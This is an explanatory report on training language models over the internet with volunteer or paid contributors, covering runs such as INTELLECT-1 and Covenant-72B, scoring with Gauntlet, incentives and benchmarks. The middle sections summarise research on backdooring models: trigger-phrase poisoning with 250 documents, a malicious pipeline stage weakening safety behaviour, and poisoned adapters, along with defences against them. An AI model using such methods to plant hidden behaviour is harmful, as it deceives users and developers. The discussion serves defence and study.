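According to Epoch AI, INTELLECT-2 was still the largest decentralized RL run as of December 2025, with more than 800 participating machines or groups of machines. Prime Intellect trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, on a larger scale but in a centralized setting, for reasons Epoch AI does not give. Epoch AI regards INTELLECT-3's success as a step toward larger decentralized runs because it also used asynchronous RL. However, it notes that companies able to afford efficient data centers have little reason to train over the internet.

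The largest geographically spread RL run that Ruan and colleagues describe trained Composer 2, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters from Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. The run used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. A single company did this training, so it doesn't show that volunteers could do the same.

Ruan and colleagues' own system, AuroraRL, addresses the slowest part of such runs, the distribution of new parameters. They found that only 1% to 3% of parameters change from one RL step to the next in the 16-bit version of the model that the generating machines use, mostly because of rounding. In the usual 16-bit format, values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If each step moves a parameter of that size by 0.000001, the learning rate in their tests, its rounded value changes about once in 120 steps.

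AuroraRL sends only the changed values, but the generating machines still have exactly the right parameters after each update. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this reduced each transfer by a factor of 79. Sending the full 16 gigabytes over a 1-gigabit-per-second link takes 128 seconds, and the reduced transfer should take under 2. In tests with models of 4 to 14 billion parameters in up to four regions, training speed came within 9% of that in a single data center with fast links.

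The same reduction would shrink INTELLECT-2's 62 gigabytes to about 0.8 gigabytes, which would take 21 seconds to download on a home connection of 300 megabits per second. The saving would probably be smaller, because each of INTELLECT-2's steps included eight updates, so more parameters would have changed. New contributors would still have to download the full model once.

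## Working with unreliable and untrusted contributors

TOPLOC works because rerunning a finished text through a model takes little computation. Contributors to pre-training send gradients or pseudo-gradients rather than text, and checking these exactly requires repeating the training that produced them. Organizers of open runs also have to handle machines that drop out in the middle of a step and give the machines' owners a reason to take part.

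### Machines that leave, fail or run slowly

Decoupled DiLoCo handles failures inside one company's data centers by updating the model as soon as a quorum of replicas has reported. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) describes DeDLOC, an older method for volunteers' computers that keeps ordinary data parallelism and divides the work among the machines that are connected. DeDLOC fixes the batch size in advance and lets each machine contribute as much of the batch as it can.

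Suppose the batch has 4,096 examples, and one fast machine processes 60 per second while two slow ones process 20 each. Together they finish in 41 seconds. If a slow machine leaves, the other two need 51 seconds. The update takes longer but still uses 4,096 examples, so the learning rate and other settings remain suitable. The machines use a distributed hash table, a small database spread across the participants' computers, to count finished examples.

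#### Averaging in groups

When the batch is complete, the peers average their gradients. Diskin and colleagues found that in most updates, at least one of several hundred volunteers had network trouble, so averaging across all of them at once would usually fail. DeDLOC therefore averages in small groups whose membership changes from round to round.

Nine peers holding the numbers 1 to 9 can arrange themselves in order in a three-by-three grid. After each row averages its numbers, every peer in the first row holds 2, every peer in the second holds 5, and every peer in the third holds 8. Each column then contains 2, 5 and 8, so averaging the columns leaves every peer with 5, the exact average of all nine. In general, n peers averaging in groups of m need log n / log m rounds.

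When 256 peers exchange data in groups of 16, it takes two rounds to reach all of them. If each peer has a 1% chance of failing, a single exchange among all 256 succeeds only 8% of the time. An exchange within a group of 16 succeeds 85% of the time, and a failure affects only that group. The software sets the group size based on the number of peers and their failure rate.

It also gives machines with faster connections more of the averaging to do. In a test with eight machines on 1-gigabit links and 16 on 200-megabit links, averaging was 1.9 times as fast as when every machine had an equal share.

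#### Joining a run in progress

DeDLOC records how many updates each peer has made. A peer that has just joined or fallen behind downloads the current parameters and optimizer data from one that is up to date. New peers download the training text in pieces, so they can start before they have all of it.

Diskin and colleagues tested the system with 40 volunteers, who trained a Bengali language model on 91 devices. After the same number of updates, the model's loss was virtually identical to that of a conventional run on eight data center GPUs. But the model had only 17 million parameters, so newcomers had little to download.

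Machines take longer to join a run when the model is larger. In Node-0, the Pluralis run with consumer GPUs, a new machine had to download 2.4 gigabytes for one layer, which takes four minutes at 80 megabits per second. Snewin reports that machines could join up to five updates late and had to restart the download if they took longer. Pluralis also gave up averaging in alternating groups. That method takes several rounds and works best with 50 to 100 peers per stage, far more than Node-0 had.

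Covenant-72B's parameters alone take up 145 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Downloading them at 500 megabits per second takes 39 minutes, nearly two training rounds. The organizers relied on spare peers so that another could quickly replace one that dropped out. On average, 24.4 peers were active, and each update used at most 20.

### How Gauntlet scores updates

Covenant-72B used a scoring system called Gauntlet to decide whose updates to include. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, first used it to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A validator, which is a program with its own copy of the current model, scores the peers' updates after each round:

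1. It picks some of the peers and applies each one's update separately to the model. It measures the loss on a small sample of text before and after.
2. It repeats the measurement on text that it had assigned to that peer for training.
3. It ranks the peers by how much they lowered the loss, and adjusts a running rating for each.
4. It checks quickly whether the other peers delivered on time, in the right format and with an up-to-date model.
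5. It publishes a list of the best peers. All peers download the updates on the list, scale them and average them.

The main score is

loss score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

where L is the loss, Δ is the peer's pseudo-gradient and β is a step size smaller than the one used in training. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the score is 0.003. These scores jump around from round to round even for a peer that does nothing differently, but the order of the peers within a round is more reliable. Gauntlet therefore feeds the order into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. The validator also has too little time to test everyone. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, it compared five peers per round.

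#### Catching copied work

All updates are public, so a peer could copy someone else's and get a good loss score without training. To detect this, the validator assigns each peer its own text and checks whether the peer's update improves the model more on that text than on other text. An update from a peer that trained on its assigned text should pass this check. A copied update comes from training on someone else's text, so it does better on the copier's assigned text only about half the time.

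The validator keeps a running average μ of the results:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × (+1 or −1)

The new result is +1 if the assigned text improved more and −1 if it improved less, and γ sets how slowly old results lose weight. A peer that passes 80% of the comparisons ends up with a μ near 0.6, while a copier who passes half of them ends up near zero. The final score is μ times the peer's rating, so copying earns almost nothing even when the copied update is excellent. The same test catches someone who registers twice and submits the same update under both names.

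In the first run, each failed quick check also cut μ by a quarter. Five failures in a row would leave 24% of it.

#### Scaling to the median

A single huge update could ruin an average before the ratings reflect it. Suppose four peers want to move a parameter by 1 and a fifth sends −50. The plain average is −9.2, so the parameter moves far in the wrong direction. Lidin and colleagues report that the software for Covenant-72B scales updates relative to their median size. If that shrinks the fifth update to −1, the average becomes 0.6, so the bad update still slows progress but can't reverse it on its own.

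### What Gauntlet misses

Gauntlet should catch peers that send noise, copy others or train an outdated model. In a simulation with three peers, Lidin and colleagues found that its ratings quickly distinguished between an ordinary peer, one that had processed twice as much text, and one that was three rounds behind. The test was small, and none of the peers was trying to fool the validator.

The 2025 paper describes two gaps. A peer may do harm that the scores don't reflect, or send one damaging update before its score falls. Scaling reduces the second danger. The first is harder to deal with, because Gauntlet measures only the loss on ordinary text. An update can lower that loss and also plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. The comparison of assigned and unassigned text doesn't help either, because it can show that a peer used its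 assigned text but not whether the peer also trained on other text.

#### How little poisoned text is enough

Planting a backdoor in a model takes surprisingly little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that contained a small number of poisoned documents. With 250 of these documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behaved normally otherwise, but 100 were not enough. The larger models were trained on more clean text, but this did not dilute the effect, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

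Poisoning threatens centralized training too, since any developer who trains on web text may pick up poisoned pages. A permissionless run adds the risk that contributors alter the text on their own machines, where the organizers can't inspect it. The experiment doesn't show how well a backdoor would survive averaging with some twenty honest peers. Gibberish is also easier to measure than a subtle behavior. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

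#### Attacks by a contributor

Two studies examined malicious participants directly, both in fine-tuning, where developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, split a 1-billion-parameter model into four pipeline stages and let an attacker control one of them. The loss on held-out text barely changed, but when the backdoor's trigger was present, the share of harmful requests the model handled safely fell from 80% to 6%. After additional safety training, the attack still worked for about 60% of the requests.

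The attacker in this experiment had the original model in advance and knew which layers it would control. Neither monitoring the loss nor a contract with the other three participants would have stopped the attack. The attack doesn't directly apply to pre-training, which starts from random parameters, so the attacker would have no finished model to prepare with.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies organizations that exchange adapters, small trainable additions to a shared model. One poisoned participant could plant a backdoor in its neighbors' adapters, with an average success rate of 48% to 63%. With the paper's defense, CHORUS, each participant compares the behavior of incoming adapters with that of its own and rejects suspicious ones. This cut the success rate to at most 2.2%, close to what a defender who knew the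 attacker's identity would achieve. In a run like Covenant-72B, all peers start each round from the same model, so a backdoor already in that model would also be in the copy a peer used for comparison.

### Robust averaging and random checks

Other defenses are designed to make the average itself hard to manipulate. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) reports the most thorough test among the studies discussed here. It replaces the plain average with a method in which each peer's contribution pulls the result toward itself, up to a limit, and the result is the point where all the pulls cancel out. Because of the limit, an attacker can shift the result only slightly in each step.

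Small shifts could still add up over thousands of steps, so the peers also check one another:

1. Before averaging, every peer publishes a hash of its gradient, a short fingerprint that changes if the gradient does.
2. After the step, a shared random draw picks some peers as validators and assigns each of them another peer to check. Attackers can neither predict nor influence the draw.
3. The validators recompute the other peers' gradients from the same data and compare the fingerprints.
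4. If a validator reports a mismatch, all peers repeat the calculation. They ban the accused if the report is correct and the accuser if it is false.

Gorbunov and colleagues trained an image classifier on 16 peers, seven of them malicious, and tried six kinds of attack. With strong capping and two validators per step, which took an eighth of the computing power, accuracy returned to its earlier level after every attack. The malicious peers were usually gone within 150 steps. Most of the attacks defeated the other defenses tested. Without an attack, strong capping lowered final accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. In a language model test, the loss was at most 1.3% higher.

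An attacker could join under many names, so newcomers have to compute correct gradients for a while before their work counts. Influence then depends on computing power rather than the number of accounts.

All six attacks tried to disrupt training, and none planted a backdoor. The method also assumes that fewer than half of the peers are malicious and that honest peers get identical results from the same calculation, which is hard to ensure when different GPUs round differently. For Covenant-72B, recomputing one peer's update would have taken eight B200 chips 20 minutes. Gauntlet needs only a few forward passes, but it measures whether an update helps and can't prove how the peer produced it.

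### Why contributors take part

Volunteers work for the finished model or for the pleasure of helping. Diskin and colleagues chose Bengali for their model because it has more than 230 million native speakers and few language models, and 30 of their 40 volunteers spoke it. Someone who wants the model to be good has little reason to fake work. But volunteers come and go as they like. The median device contributed about a day and a half of GPU time, and activity fell in the last three days, probably because volunteers could see on a public dashboard that the model had stopped improving. Taking part also burdens a volunteer's internet connection, since the average device used about 7 gigabytes of traffic per hour. Diskin and colleagues call recruiting volunteers an open question.

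Payment makes the supply of machines more predictable. Even the Bengali run added 16 rented cloud GPUs to its volunteers' GPUs. But if organizers pay by the hour, a supplier earns the same for a useless update as for a good one, which is a serious risk with anonymous suppliers, though a small one with an established cloud company. Paying for results solves this only to the extent that organizers can measure them. Pluralis's plan to share a model's future income would reward contributors for making the model useful, but they would have to wait for the money and might never get any.

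#### Blockchain tokens

Covenant-72B paid by result, in tokens of a blockchain called Bittensor. Gauntlet's 2025 version sets each peer's share of the reward as

share = (score − lowest score)² / sum of the same quantity for all peers

Each peer's reward is proportional to the square of its margin over the lowest score, so three peers that score 3, 1 and 0 points above the lowest receive 90%, 10% and nothing. Squaring is meant to make one strong peer with ten GPUs more profitable than ten weak peers, because the ten would cause more traffic and take up more places.

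Competition for token rewards may have improved the first model. For half of the run, it learned faster per round than a conventionally trained one, and Lidin and colleagues suspect that peers processed more text than the standard script required. They could not measure how much text the peers used, so the comparison is weak evidence about efficiency.

Token rewards also give contributors a reason to cheat. They can collect rewards without doing the work by copying updates or creating duplicate accounts, the main targets of Gauntlet's checks. The tokens can lose value quickly, too. In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, announced that it was leaving Bittensor, and the price of Bittensor's token fell from $338 to $285 within two hours, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). A contributor who had bought hardware in the hope of earning tokens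 would have borne that loss.

### The central points that remain

Anyone with suitable hardware could join Covenant-72B, but the run still depended on a few parties:

- The validator decided whose updates counted. Bittensor combines the scores of several validators to set rewards, but in the 2025 version of Gauntlet the validator with the most tokens at stake supplied the list of contributors and the saved copies of the model. A peer that ignored the list would have drifted away from the shared model and lost its rating.
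- Cloudflare, an internet company, stored every update. Peers uploaded to its servers and downloaded from them, which avoided the trouble of connecting home computers directly and let the validator inspect each update. Lidin and colleagues concede that such a system is only as reliable as the cloud provider.
- Bittensor registered the peers and paid them.
- Covenant AI chose the model design and the training text, and prepared the text for the peers. It also steered the run. When fewer peers took part than planned, the team held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps. It also decided when to lower the outer learning rate, and it carried out the final fine-tuning itself.

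Control of Bittensor is in dispute. Three people manage upgrades to the network, but Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, claims that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves alone is really in charge, and accuses him of suspending token payments to Covenant's projects. Steeves, who also co-wrote the 2025 Gauntlet paper, denies that he can suspend them, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. Covenant AI says it will continue decentralized training elsewhere, so it evidently regards the blockchain as replaceable.

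In whitelisted runs such as INTELLECT-1, the gatekeepers are more obvious: they are the organizers, who approve contributors. Lidin and colleagues also classify Psyche Consilience, a run with a 40-billion-parameter model, as whitelisted. Approval replaces some of the checking that a permissionless run needs, because organizers know whom to exclude if something goes wrong, but it does not detect a backdoor planted by an approved contributor.

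A whitelisted run can be less centralized in other respects. The Bengali volunteers needed the organizers' approval, but their computers exchanged gradients directly and no validator ranked them. The run needed a storage service for the training text and at least one "backbone" peer, an inexpensive server that was always online to help newcomers connect and to save the model. INTELLECT-1's machines also exchanged updates among themselves, but they exchanged partial sums, which make it hard to tell who contributed what. Covenant-72B kept updates separate so that its validator could judge each stranger individually, but this required a central store.

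Although Node-0 was open to the public, a server called the "authorizer" admitted machines to the run, and new machines found the others through seed nodes. According to Snewin, Node-0's only protection against malicious peers was a weak check that they were running unmodified code.

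## What open and crowdsourced projects have built

Language models trained from scratch over the internet by groups of contributors grew from 17 million parameters in 2021 to 72 billion in 2026. The largest well-documented one, Covenant-72B, performs about as well as models of similar size trained in data centers in 2023 and 2024.

### From volunteer science to language models

Scientists were pooling volunteers' computers long before anyone trained language models this way. Folding@home, which simulates the movements of proteins, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak, according to Kryś and colleagues. Slow connections hardly matter here, because each computer finishes its share alone and sends in the result. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that Jaghouar and colleagues cite as a forerunner, divided its work similarly. Volunteers' computers played practice games, and a central server trained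 the neural network on those games.

Training a language model together is harder because the computers have to keep merging their results. The 40 volunteers who trained the Bengali model in 2021 showed it could be done, though with a very small model. Max Ryabinin, a researcher on that run, later co-wrote the SWARM paper and the INTELLECT-1 technical report.

Startups began entering the field around the start of 2024. Kryś and colleagues estimate that six of them had raised a combined $145 million by mid-2025, including $50 million for Nous Research, $20 million for Prime Intellect and $7.6 million for Pluralis.

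The table lists the main runs. Compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, and a dash marks missing information.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Contributors | Hardware | Admission | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali model | 2021 | 17 million | – | – | 40 volunteers | Volunteers' GPUs and 16 rented ones | Whitelisted | – |
| INTELLECT-1 | Oct–Nov 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 30 | Up to 112 H100s | Whitelisted | Open source |
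| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | – | – | Whitelisted | – |
| Node-0 | 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 303 | Over 1,700 consumer GPUs | Permissionless | – |
| Covenant-72B | 2025–26 | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 | At least 8 B200s per peer | Permissionless | Apache |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines | Mostly consumer GPUs | Permissionless | – |
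| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | One company | 48 rented A100s | No outsiders | – |
| Teutonic-I | Jun–Aug 2026 | 8.6 billion | – | – | – | Contributors' choice | Open competition | Apache 2.0 |

The number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to how much compute its training used. Orion-100B has the most parameters in the table, but its developers stopped training after so little text that Covenant-72B used about 700 times as much compute.

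### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 42 days, from October 10 to November 22, 2024. The 30 contributors included both companies, such as Hugging Face and Hyperbolic, and individuals, many of whom used pseudonyms. Their machines were in up to eight data centers in five countries.

The run began with four machines of eight H100s each and grew to 14 machines. Since the organizers did not know how much computing time they would receive, they kept the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowered it only in the last fifth. This let them decide late how much text to train on. They added machines every few days, pausing training for 30 to 60 minutes each time while the new machine copied the model. Once, four of 12 machines dropped out together, and the team restarted from a saved copy.

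The finished model performed roughly as well as the smaller models Meta released in 2023. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Jaghouar and colleagues report 37.5% for INTELLECT-1, 35.1% for LLaMA-7B and 46.9% for LLaMA-13B. All three were trained on 1 trillion tokens. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a description, INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3%, well below LLaMA-7B's 78.2%. INTELLECT-1's training text may explain part of this pattern, since more than half of it came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

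Epoch AI puts INTELLECT-1's overall ability close to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period trained with a similar amount of compute. If so, limited compute explains most of INTELLECT-1's weakness, and training over the internet did little harm. However, Qwen2.5-Coder was built for programming, so it is an odd comparison for a general model.

After pre-training, Prime Intellect worked with Arcee AI to turn INTELLECT-1 into a chat model. They ran 16 rounds of fine-tuning and eight of preference training, then merged the best candidates. Its MMLU score rose to 49.9%. The team also trained the model to imitate the output probabilities of Llama-3.1-405B, so some of the improvement came from a model that Meta had trained in a data center.

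### Consilience 40B

Nous Research began with a 15-billion-parameter test run in 2024, as it recounts in *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*. It then used Psyche, its network for distributed training, to pre-train Consilience 40B with the DeMo optimizer. By the rule of thumb, the Consilience run took almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1.

Consilience nevertheless scored lower than the other model on all seven benchmarks that Lidin and colleagues used to compare them. Its 24.2% on MMLU is about what a model would get by guessing, since each question has four possible answers.

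Lidin and colleagues were testing a competitor's model and had to run it with different software from the other models. The checkpoint came from the first stage of a project that they describe as still in progress. Part of the model's training text came from FineWeb-2, a multilingual collection, which may have lowered its scores on English tests. The DeMo optimizer could also have lowered them, but nobody has tested this by training the same model on the same text with a standard optimizer.

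Nous presents the Consilience run as a test of the technology. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous calls it the largest distributed pre-training run up to that time and announces a move "from provability to performance", with several new models training at once.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI was training a 72-billion-parameter model when Epoch AI wrote about the run in December 2025, and Covenant AI published its paper in March 2026. The run used the SparseLoCo compression method and the Gauntlet scoring system, both described in earlier sections. The model has a conventional 80-layer design similar to that of Meta's Llama 3.

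#### Who took part, and what it cost

Each round included updates from up to 20 peers, 16.9 on average. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 different participants over the whole run, based on registrations on the Bittensor blockchain. They call this figure a lower bound because a registration can pass to a new owner, but it could also be too high because one person or company can hold several registrations.

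The paper gives the amount of text as about 1.1 trillion tokens, which makes 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Its other figures suggest slightly more:

- Each peer processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, and each round had 30 steps.
- With 16.9 peers, that is about 199 million tokens per round.
- Over 6,190 rounds, it comes to 1.23 trillion tokens.

TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B*, an article in a publication that covers Bittensor, also gives roughly 1.2 trillion.

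At about 21 minutes per round, 6,190 rounds take 91 days. In *Orion-100B*, a post about a competing project, Cruz puts the rent for one peer's eight B200 chips at about $50 an hour. At that rate, the peers whose updates went into the model used about $1.8 million of computing. Including the active peers whose updates were left out, the total is about $2.7 million. Neither figure includes earlier experiments or staff.

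#### Benchmark results

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two earlier decentralized models and three trained in data centers. LLM360 K2 is an open-source model from 2024, and Meta released the LLaMA-2 models in 2023. The models received no worked examples in these tests, which is one reason INTELLECT-1's MMLU score is lower here than in its own report. The last column shows the average across all seven benchmarks.

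| Model | Where trained | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 63.7 | 49.0 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 70.3 | 57.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Data center | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7 | 76.2 | 61.3 |
| LLM360 K2 | Data center | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 82.9 | 69.3 |
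| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 80.6 | 69.6 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data center | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 84.3 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B is far better than the two earlier decentralized models and about as good as K2, which took slightly more compute to train. It trails LLaMA-2-70B by less than two points on average, though it was trained with only a little over half the compute. This is good evidence that a permissionless run can produce a sound model at this scale.

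Covenant-72B is weaker evidence that the method does not reduce quality. Its lead on MMLU comes entirely from the last 14.2 billion tokens of training, about 1.3% of the total, when the team replaced most of the web text with instructions, code, math and synthetic text. This raised its MMLU score from 62.5, three points behind both large baselines, to 67.1, while four of the other six scores fell slightly.

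Lidin and colleagues attribute the model's lower scores on HellaSwag and other tests to differences in data and training recipes. If so, the same differences could explain its higher scores on others. They add that small experiments on identical text showed gains over a conventional optimizer, but there was no such control run with 72 billion parameters.

The chat version's results are similarly mixed. It follows instructions better than the chat versions of K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, scoring 64.7% on the IFEval benchmark against their 45.5% and 40.7%. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 55.0%, behind K2's 69.8% and LLaMA-2-70B's 63.2%. Covenant AI did the fine-tuning centrally on examples it chose itself, so these scores depend heavily on work done outside the network.

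#### Compared with newer open-weight models

Matching LLaMA-2 was no longer impressive in 2026. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter, describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned by 2026.

DeepSeek-V3, released with open weights in December 2024, took about seven times as much compute as Covenant-72B and was trained on 13 times as much text. As of late 2026, the leading open-weight models are much more capable than it is. Covenant-72B also lacks features that users now expect. It learned to handle 8,192 tokens of context only during fine-tuning, after pre-training on sequences of 2,048, and the team deliberately left long step-by-step reasoning examples out of the fine-tuning data.

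### Claims to larger models

Two other companies say they have trained larger models. 0G Labs (2026) said in a press release, a few days after the publicity about Covenant-72B, that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model, DiLoCoX-107B, in July 2025 over links of 1 gigabit per second, using technology it had developed with the telephone company China Mobile. Readers can't tell from the parameter count how much training took place without also knowing the number of tokens. 0G also said it was training the model again in public and would release the weights, checkpoints and benchmark results at the end, which suggests that outsiders could not fully check the original.

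Orion-100B, from the company Macrocosmos, is better documented but was never meant to be a finished model. It used IOTA, a system that splits the layers among contributors as Pluralis does. Macrocosmos rented 48 A100 chips in five US data centers, arranged them as three replicas of 16 stages each, and trained for about two days before stopping because of the cost. While training, the system processed about 9,000 tokens per second. At that speed, training on the 2 trillion tokens usually recommended for a model of this size would take seven years, though more replicas would shorten this.

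Cruz says training ran at about 65% of the speed of equivalent chips in one data center, not counting pauses to merge replicas. The result is useful for a pipeline of this size, but the machines were all of the same type and one company controlled them. Macrocosmos had opened IOTA to the public earlier, in June 2025, with a 15-billion-parameter model, but overload and attacks brought the system down almost immediately. The company spent most of the following year on a model a tenth of that size.

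### What became of the projects

Prime Intellect turned to reinforcement learning with INTELLECT-2, then trained INTELLECT-3 in a conventional centralized setting. According to Kryś and colleagues, the startups had hoped to match o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, by the end of 2025.

Nous Research then moved to smaller models. The Psyche Foundation has published several with 4 billion parameters, and their names suggest that Nous was comparing different mixtures of training text. Nous also used Psyche to fine-tune existing models. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes training the same model twice, once centrally and once on 24 Psyche nodes. It reports that the Psyche version did better and that communication added no time because it overlapped entirely with training. The two runs used different optimizers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the network, but it is one of the few direct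 comparisons of centralized and distributed training at a useful size.

#### Covenant AI and its successor on Bittensor

Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, a month after the paper came out, after the dispute with Jacob Steeves. According to *Checkpoint-One*, a company progress report, it had been building three platforms on the network, for pre-training, computing power and reinforcement learning. Its founder said in a statement on X, reported by The Block, that new projects would follow elsewhere.

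Steeves replaced Covenant's system with a competition called Teutonic. In TAO Daily's *teutonic is live*, he promises that it will train a model with 1 trillion parameters. The main model to come out of it by August 2026 had 8.6 billion, although its developers market it as a 10-billion-parameter model. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the page from which users can download it, explains the competition:

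1. The best model so far is the "king". Anyone can download it and train it further with any text, hardware or method.
2. An evaluation program runs the king and the challenger on the same passages and compares their losses.
3. The challenger becomes king if its loss is lower by more than 0.0015, with a statistical margin for chance.

The competition lasted 70 days, and 203 of the 2,163 challengers became king. Unlike every other method in this account, this one does not merge contributors' work. Each improvement comes from one contributor working alone, so contributors' machines need no connection to one another during training. But more than 90% of challengers lost, and their training contributed nothing to the final model. TAO Daily reports that the reigning king received all of the token rewards.

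Teutonic-I's published scores are high for a model of its size, but nobody has reproduced them. Its reported MMLU score is 75.3%, compared with 67.1% for Covenant-72B, which has eight times as many parameters. The developers have not documented any check for benchmark questions in the training text, and contributors were free to train on text written by stronger models.

Another of Steeves's projects is closer to Covenant's approach. TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model* reports that he started a 3-billion-parameter run on 128 strangers' machines in five minutes, for about five of Bittensor's tokens. Those figures show how quickly a run can begin but don't measure the quality of the finished model.

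### How much each project published

Publishing a model's weights lets people use it. Researchers also need the training text and code to repeat a run or check whether the model was trained on the benchmark questions. Intermediate checkpoints, copies saved at different points in training, let them study how a model's abilities develop.

| Project | Weights | Intermediate checkpoints | Training text | Code and logs |
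|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Base and chat models | Yes | Published, including fine-tuning data | Training software, public dashboard |
| Consilience 40B | Yes | – | Sources named | – |
| Covenant-72B | Base and chat models | Yes | Main source named, final mixture described by type | Not in the paper's list of releases |
| Teutonic-I | Yes, but without the tokenizer | – | 12 unnamed datasets | Code for running the model |

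INTELLECT-1 is the most complete release. Covenant-72B's main data source, a web collection called DCLM, is public, but the final mixture, which greatly affected the MMLU score, is known only in outline: about 27% instructions, 20% synthetic web text, 15% code, 13% math and 25% ordinary web text. The training code was almost certainly not secret, since strangers had to run it.

Teutonic-I is the least transparent, even though anyone could enter the competition. Its developers did not collect the contributors' training methods in one place, and the download lacks the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model processes.

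A model can also be open without open participation. In September 2026 the Marin project began training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters on donated computing power. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says that all code, experiments and training logs are public. Outsiders can follow the run live, and the team has published a prediction of the model's final score. The model uses 23 billion parameters for each token and should be trained on 18 trillion tokens by December 1. That would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

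### What open-source AI gains

The builders of these projects mainly argue that pooled training would make AI development less dependent on a few companies and states. Jaghouar and colleagues write that the rising cost of training concentrates AI in those hands, which creates points of control and increases the risk of misuse. They see open-source AI as the best counterweight but say it has never had enough computing power to match the largest closed developers. Pooling machines would help supply that power. One peer in the Covenant-72B run would have needed more than four years to do the work that the group did in three months.

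At present, anyone can download better models than the ones described here. Kryś and colleagues point out that decentralized training would matter more if the companies that usually release open-weight models stopped doing so. The ability to train a model from scratch would then be worth having even if the resulting model were somewhat less capable.

So far these projects are only partly independent of large technology companies. INTELLECT-1 uses Meta's model design and tokenizer, and Covenant-72B combines a Llama-style design with Google's tokenizer. All the large runs used NVIDIA chips.

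#### Idle machines and private data

Nous argues that data centers around the world contain idle chips, and that more chips fall idle as large companies buy newer ones. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece, extends the argument to personal devices. It argues that people have already paid for these devices, while about half of a data center's cost goes into facilities and cooling.

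The runs to date offer little support for this. The article says that Covenant-72B was trained entirely outside corporate data centers, but its peers needed data-center servers, and INTELLECT-1 ran in up to eight data centers. Pluralis-8B did use consumer GPUs, but with at most about 60 contributor machines at a time, far fewer than the "thousands" in the article. It is also unclear how many of Covenant-72B's chips would otherwise have been idle, since contributors received tokens and may have rented hardware to earn them.

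Private data could be a more distinctive advantage, because a centralized developer would struggle to get it. Kryś and colleagues suggest that people and organizations might allow training on their conversations, car sensor data or security camera footage if the data never left their own computers. But none of the pre-training projects has tried this. INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B all relied mainly on public collections of web text and code chosen by the organizers.

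Shared ownership is also mostly a plan. Covenant-72B's license lets everyone use the model, so the contributors have no more rights to it than anyone else. Their reward was Bittensor's volatile token. Pluralis did not use its income-sharing plan in its public run.

#### Hardware and cheaper alternatives

Few people can afford to take part in the largest runs. At $50 an hour, one place in the Covenant-72B run would have cost about $109,000 for the full 91 days. Cruz says such a run is permissionless at the protocol level but that "almost no one can join". He is promoting a rival system in which a contributor would need only one GPU, at $1.25 an hour. His 100-billion-parameter run has not yet shown that this system works with outside contributors.

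For most purposes, fine-tuning a released model is much cheaper than training a new one. Covenant AI's fine-tuning used 14.8 billion tokens, about 1.4% of the amount used for pre-training. Someone who starts from a better open-weight model can pay only for fine-tuning and end up with a better product. The startups often do this too. INTELLECT-2 builds on QwQ-32B, and Nous's *Hermes Agent* page lists the largest Hermes 4 model as based on Llama-3.1-405B.

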